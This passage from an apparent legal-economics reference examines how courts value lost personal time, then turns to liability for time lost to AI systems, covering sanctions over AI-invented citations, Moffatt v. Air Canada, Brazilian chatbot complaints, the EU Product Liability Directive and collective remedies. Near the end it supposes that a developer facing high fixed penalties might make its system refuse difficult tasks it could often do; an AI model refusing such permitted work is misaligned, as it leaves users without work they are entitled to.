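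A more serious problem is that people will pay far more than €2.50 to save an hour. The studies Visscher reviews include values of €6.35 an hour for leisure travel in Spain and €7.09 for non-business travel in Britain. Lyft customers paid the equivalent of $19.38 an hour. Visscher sets these studies aside because their values partly reflect money, such as the chance to earn more. But he also argues that damages should equal what victims would have paid to avoid the loss, and they would have paid for the whole hour. If a company can save a customer an hour by spending €5, a customer who values the hour at €7 would want the company to spend it, but damages of €2.50 give the company no reason to do so.

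In *It's About Time*, Frisch attacks the courts' refusal to pay for lost leisure in contract cases. He argues that this refusal is unfair to victims and weakens deterrence, and he rejects the idea that lost time is just an everyday part of life. To show that courts could value lost leisure, he points to hedonic damages, which forensic economists calculate for the lost enjoyment of life. He finds the existing hedonic models either too cumbersome or biased towards some people's time, and proposes a measure intended to avoid both faults.

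A single hourly rate for everyone would be one way to meet Frisch's two requirements, because it would be simple and would value a cleaner's Saturday as much as a banker's. The arguments about the fairness of standard values apply to damages too, but the case for equal rates is stronger here than in pricing a faster service, because a claimant has already lost the time and isn't deciding whether to buy an improvement.

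### Trivial claims, proof and double recovery

Judges worry that paying for personal time would fill the courts with trivial claims. That worry is exaggerated for individual lawsuits, because hardly anyone would sue over twenty minutes on hold, which is worth $6.76 at the US health department's rate for unpaid time. The worry is more realistic for class actions, where a million such customers would have a claim worth almost $6.8 million. But wasting 333,000 hours of customers' time does considerable harm, and dismissing the claim because each share is small would do nothing to deter it. Courts could set a minimum for individual claims and still allow collective ones.

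Another version of the worry is that one careless act can have too many victims to compensate. Furman quotes a federal appeals court that doubted whether a careless driver who blocks a road should owe damages to every worker who clocks in late. Such damages could ruin a driver over a moment's inattention. The argument is weaker against a company that decides in advance how many people will answer its phones, because the company can foresee how many hours of callers' time it will waste and compare them with the cost of more staff.

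Proof is a harder problem, because people get no receipts for lost hours and claimants have a reason to exaggerate them. Honest people can also be badly wrong about time, as the developers in METR's study were. Equifax's settlement accepted claims of up to ten hours on trust and asked for documents above that. In customer service cases, the company often has the best evidence in its call and chat logs. A court could require the company to produce them, though they wouldn't show the time a customer spent gathering papers before a call.

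Double recovery is a risk whenever someone claims for the same hours in two ways. An Idaho court warned that telling a jury to consider both "lost time" and "lost earnings" could produce a duplicate award. Suppose a worker takes eight hours off without pay to deal with a faulty car and loses $240. Adding eight hours of personal time at $20 an hour would bring the award to $400, but the worker would have spent those hours at work anyway. The only other loss is that waiting at a garage may be more unpleasant than working.

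The General Motors owners' claims could overlap in a less obvious way. If buyers pay less for a recalled car partly because they expect to spend time on repairs, the fall in its value already reflects some of that time. An owner who recovered both the fall in value and the repair hours might be paid twice for some of those hours. The EU's flight rules deal with overlap more simply by letting a court deduct the fixed payment from any further damages for the same delay.

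### Ways of setting the sum

The choice of method matters most for people who lose time outside paid work. The table applies several of the methods to a person who loses six or sixty hours, all on days off, assuming the claim is otherwise valid.

| Method | Six hours | Sixty hours |
|---|---|---|
| Lost earnings, as in Maine | $0 | $0 |
| Fixed sum, as in New York for deceptive practices | $50 | $50 |
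| Hourly rate with a limit, as in the Equifax settlement | $150 | $500 |
| Visscher's average hourly rate | €15 | €150 |
| Judge's discretion, as in *Jarvis* | not known in advance | not known in advance |

Lost earnings are usually easy to document, and they are the right measure when a claimant has missed paid work. But this measure values all other lost time at zero, which is wrong for almost everyone. It also gives companies no reason to avoid wasting people's evenings, when many customers deal with their bills.

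A fixed sum is cheap to administer and works well when failures are similar, as flight delays are, but badly when one customer loses an hour and another loses a week. Raising the payment in steps as the delay grows would reduce this problem but cause more arguments over which step applies.

Discretion lets a judge consider a missed wedding or a child's illness, but it also makes awards hard to predict. The two courts in *Jarvis* considered the same facts and awarded sums that differed by a factor of four. Companies can't respond sensibly to a cost they can't predict, and customers can't tell whether a claim is worth making.

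Compensation at a flat hourly rate rises with the time lost and doesn't depend on the claimant's job. This seems the best default for lost personal time, provided that the rate is close to what people would pay to save an hour and that people with small claims don't have to document every minute. The Equifax rate meets the first condition better than Visscher's does. The 20-hour limit in Equifax is harder to defend, because it reduces compensation for the people who lost the most time.

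## Liability for time lost to AI systems

Some lawyers have already had to pay for time that others lost, at rates far above Equifax's $25 an hour, because they filed documents citing court decisions that an AI system had invented. Their opponents, and usually the judge as well, spent hours looking for cases that don't exist.

### Costs orders over invented citations

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute in the Central District of California (2025), a lawyer used AI tools to outline a brief and sent the outline to a second law firm, which copied the research into the brief. Nobody at either firm checked the research. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cited decisions didn't exist. Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to settle disputes over evidence, at first found the cited authorities persuasive, but changed his mind when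 he tried to look them up. He made the two firms pay for his time and for part of the time the other side spent.

*Over $24K in Sanctions for Alleged AI Hallucinations in Case Against FIFA* (2025), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, covers a Puerto Rico case with at least 55 defective citations. The lawyers denied using AI, but the judge thought the number of errors suggested otherwise. *$55K Sanctions Related in Part to AI-Hallucination-Filled Court Filings* (2026), from the same blog, describes *Heimkes*, an Alabama case in which the defence itemised every hour its lawyers and other staff had spent on one lawyer's misstatements of law, including invented cases.

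| Case | Time the opponents billed | What they got | What the court's time cost the lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lacey*, May 2025 | nearly $25,000 | $5,000 | $26,100 |
| Puerto Rico, September 2025 | about $60,000 | just over $24,000 | nothing |
| *Heimkes*, March 2026 | 218.9 hours at $110 to $359 an hour | $55,597 | nothing |

The *Heimkes* award comes to about $254 an hour. The judge found 218.9 hours reasonable because the court had spent a similar amount of time on the same filings. At the same rate, the court's hours would be worth about another $55,000, but nobody has to pay for them. Wilner could charge for his time because, unlike a sitting judge, he billed for his work on the case, and the defendant had already paid those fees. A self-represented litigant who spent 200 hours checking fake citations would normally have no lawyer's bill to pass on.

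Courts often don't compensate even billed time in full, because these orders are meant mainly to deter. Wilner saw no need for full compensation, and the Puerto Rico judge cut the claim by 60%, partly because the lawyers worked for small firms. Collecting the money can also take time. A New York lawyer gave his opponents the "runaround" when they tried to collect, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

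Britain has also tried to prevent this loss of time. The Law Society of Ireland's *Solicitors under probe after false citations* reports that an Upper Tribunal judge complained that judges were wasting time searching for invented authorities. Lawyers who apply for judicial review must now sign a statement that the cases they cite exist. This seems sensible, because the lawyer can check each case once so that several other people don't have to.

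In all these cases, the person who relied on the AI pays, not its developer. The courts based their orders on duties that lawyers owe them. AI developers owe no such duties, so the orders give little help to a user who wants a developer to pay for lost time.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A company that puts a chatbot on its website is easier to hold responsible. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was booking flights after a grandmother's death. Air Canada's chatbot said customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued, but it linked to a page stating that the airline didn't accept applications after travel. Moffatt paid full fare and applied for the reduction, which Air Canada refused.

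In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. Rivers (2024), deciding the case for British Columbia's small claims tribunal, rejected this and held that the airline is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a chatbot or an ordinary page. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. A company that could require such checks could make its customers spend their own time catching its errors.

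The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88, the difference between the fares paid and the bereavement fares. Interest and tribunal fees raised the total to C$812.02. None of it was for lost time, although Moffatt had exchanged emails with the airline for about three months. Moffatt hadn't claimed for that time, so the tribunal didn't have to decide whether to award anything for it.

Rivers aimed to put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the wrong advice. Taken literally, that aim would require compensation for the hours Moffatt spent seeking a refund. If the emails and forms took ten hours, valuing that time at C$25 an hour would have raised the damages by more than a third. But the tribunal used the usual measure for such cases, which compares prices and leaves out time.

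*Moffatt* is a modest precedent. Business Law Today points out that it isn't a court decision. The conversation also took place a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot was probably much simpler than today's. But the reasoning doesn't depend on the technology and would apply equally to a language model.

### Brazilian customers and their bots

Brazil's theory of productive deviation seems well suited to cases involving bad chatbots. Ramos (2026), in *Atendimento por IA vira labirinto para o consumidor*, describes two typical cases. Marcos Lacerda bought a refrigerator online and received a smaller, cheaper one. The shop's chatbot accepted only answers from its menu, none of which fitted his problem. He spent two days rephrasing his request before going to a branch, where the manager arranged an exchange. Renata Aragão lost her home internet connection over a bill she had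 already paid. None of the company's phone, WhatsApp and website chat services accepted her proof of payment. After she complained to the company's ombudsman and through a government website, a human employee called the next day and fixed the problem.

Neither customer went to court, and they might well have lost if they had, as most consumers did in the rulings Felker and colleagues studied. But they would have had better evidence than someone who waited in a bank queue, because a saved chat can show when the customer first asked for a person and how often the bot repeated itself. A lawyer quoted by Correio Braziliense (2025) says Brazilian courts accept messages from a company's official chatbot as evidence, and advises customers to keep screenshots or recordings.

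Since 2 November 2026, Brazil's central bank has required the financial institutions it supervises to offer human help in real time, both by phone and through digital channels. Customers benefit from this rule without having to prove how many hours they lost.

### What the EU's new product liability law covers

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to adopt it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, although a substantial update can bring them under the new ones.

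Claimants don't have to prove that the maker was careless. They have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused one of three kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health;
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for work.

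The directive's list of compensable damage doesn't include lost time or pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that doesn't follow from injury to a person or damage to property. A freelancer who loses a day's pay because an AI system wrote unusable code can't claim for it. An employer whose staff spend their days correcting AI output can't claim either, because only individuals can.

Lost time can still be compensated when it results from a type of damage listed in the directive. If an AI agent gives a household robot a bad instruction that injures someone, and the person misses a month of work, they can recover the lost pay. Whether they can also be compensated for a month of lost evenings depends on national law, because the directive leaves compensation for non-material losses to each country.

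Data is the most relevant category for AI users. If an agent deletes someone's family photos, the owner can claim the cost of a recovery service, but may have no financial loss to claim for if they spend a whole day restoring the photos from a free backup. The rules therefore favour people who pay an expert over those who do the work themselves, as the American data breach rulings do.

The directive generally bars member states from making its liability rules stricter or looser, so they can't simply add lost time to its list of compensable harms when they write it into national law. They can still allow compensation for lost time under other laws, such as contract law. A 2019 directive on digital services gives consumers the right to have a faulty service fixed, pay less for it or end the contract, but it too leaves damages to national law.

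In 2022, the European Commission also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove that a company had been careless and that its carelessness had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal probably makes little difference to people who have only lost time, because whether a lost hour counts as damage would still have depended on national law.

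### What a user would have to prove

Even where the law allows claims for lost time, an AI developer's contract may block or limit them. Software companies commonly exclude indirect losses and cap liability for other losses at what the customer has recently paid. If the cap is a year's fees at $20 a month, a user can recover at most $240, which covers fewer than 13 hours at $19 an hour. Someone on a free plan might get nothing. Courts in the EU and Britain can strike down unfair limits under consumer law, but business customers have less protection. Air Canada also relied on its contract in *Moffatt*, but the argument failed because the airline never gave the tribunal a copy of the relevant terms, an omission other companies could easily avoid.

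The user must then show that a fault caused the loss. A wrong answer isn't enough, since every current AI system makes mistakes. If a system fails 30% of the time and no developer could have done better at a similar cost, its failures are hard to call a fault. The user would need evidence that a better design was available or that the developer had promised a better result. When another company has built a product on the developer's model, the two companies can blame each other.

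Developers will also say that the user should have checked. A Florida pastor has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT dismissed his symptoms of a blood clot in the lung. OpenAI replies that people shouldn't use the chatbot for diagnosis (Carneiro, 2026, *Homem processa ChatGPT após suposto erro de diagnóstico e conselho médico*). That case concerns harm to health, but a developer could make the same argument about lost time. *Moffatt* gives users only a partial answer to this argument, because Air Canada was contradicting itself about its own fares. A developer whose chatbot misstates an airline's fares is in a better position than Air Canada was, especially if it warned users that answers may be wrong.

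Such a warning can hurt users whether or not they check the system's output. The developer can blame users who don't check for the time they lose later, and can argue that users who do check accepted that work when they chose to use the system. A fairer rule would let users claim for time spent on checking that a better design would have made unnecessary, and on redoing work after an error that a reasonable check would have missed.

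People also can't recover fees for checking they didn't do. In a California case, a court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations but awarded the opposing lawyers no fees for dealing with them. According to the ABA Journal, the opposing lawyers hadn't alerted the court to the fabrications and seemed to have learned of them from the court.

Finally, the user must establish a baseline. In the 20-minute task from the start of this reference, a failed attempt takes 28 minutes in total, 20 of them spent redoing the work by hand. How much time the user lost depends on what the developer did wrong:

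- If it misled the user into trying a system that was never suitable, the user would otherwise have worked by hand for 20 minutes, so the loss is 8 minutes.
- If it promised a working system, the user would otherwise have finished in 8 minutes, so the loss is 20 minutes.

The developer might reply that the system has saved the same user far more time on other days. Someone who does the task ten times, with three failures, loses 24 minutes on the failures but saves 84 on the successes. *Moffatt* suggests that a court should ignore the successes, because the tribunal compared what happened with what would have happened without that particular mistake. An airline that gives most callers correct advice still has to pay the one it misled. But the successes clearly matter if the user complains that the whole product is a waste of time.

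The 20 minutes are also hard to prove, because the user did the task only once and may misremember how long it took. The lawyers in *Heimkes* could document 218.9 hours because lawyers, unlike most people, routinely record what they do and for how long.

### A million users who each lose eight minutes

Suppose a fault makes a million users each lose 8 minutes. At $19 an hour, roughly the Lyft value, each loses about $2.53. Together they lose 133,000 hours, worth about $2.5 million. Nobody will sue individually for $2.53 when Moffatt's tribunal fees were C$125. If the developer could have prevented the fault for $1 million, it should have done so, but without some collective remedy it has little financial reason to.

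The table compares what the developer would pay under several remedies, excluding legal costs. Where users have to apply for money, it assumes that 5% do.

| Remedy | Developer pays | Is it cheaper to prevent the fault for $1 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Class action, with unclaimed money going to charity | $2.5 million | yes |
| Class action, with unclaimed money returned to the developer | $127,000 | no |
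| Fixed payment of $5, sent automatically | $5 million | yes |
| Fixed payment of $5, on request | $250,000 | no |
| Automatic credit of $2 on the next bill | up to $2 million | yes |
| Fine of $10 million, with a one in four chance of being caught | $2.5 million on average | yes |

Whether users have to apply for compensation matters more here than the choice of remedy. A claim form that takes 8 minutes to fill in wastes as much time as the fault did, so most people are right to ignore it. The developer can usually identify the affected accounts from its logs and pay them without requiring a claim.

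**Class actions** hold the developer responsible for the whole loss at once, but they are expensive. If lawyers take 30% of the $2.5 million, each user gets $1.77, minus the cost of sending it. In the US, companies can often avoid class actions through terms that require each customer to go to arbitration alone. Users also don't all lose 8 minutes, since some are blocked while others are at lunch. An average is good enough for deterrence, but a judge may consider the differences too large for a single case.

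**Fixed compensation** avoids arguments over each user's minutes, but somebody has to choose the amount. Oregon's fines for invented citations show why a set amount might not deter misuse. The state's Court of Appeals set them at $500 for each false citation and $1,000 for each false quotation. A federal judge there applied the same rates to 15 invented cases and 8 false quotations, for a total of $15,500. According to Vaquill AI's *Oregon AI Sanction*, he worried that lawyers who knew the fines in advance might decide that using a chatbot for their research was worth the risk. He therefore also made the two lawyers in the case pay $94,704 of their opponents' fees.

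A known price is a problem mainly when it is too low. The $15,500 was about a sixth of what the false citations and quotations had cost the other side in fees. If the price had covered all the time everyone lost, few lawyers would have found it worth paying. If the price is too high, such as $5 for each failure, a developer would spend up to $5 million to prevent a loss of $2.5 million, or make its system refuse difficult tasks that it could often do.

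**Service credits** cost little to administer, and companies can offer them without a court ruling or a new law. But online services usually give credits for outages, and a system that promptly returns a wrong answer isn't down. A discount on the next bill doesn't help users who cancel or who use the service for free. When an employer pays for the subscription, it gets the credit even if its staff lost their own free time.

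**Regulatory fines** avoid paying out a million small sums. A regulator can demand the developer's logs and set the fine high enough to allow for faults it never discovers, as in the table. But users get nothing, and a regulator with many responsibilities may not pursue a fault that cost each person 8 minutes. Fines based on a developer's own records also give the developer a reason to keep worse records. Regulators can avoid that problem by requiring particular safeguards instead, such as the access to human staff that Brazil's central bank now demands. A safeguard is easier to inspect than a count of lost minutes, but it covers only the ways of wasting time that the regulator has thought of.
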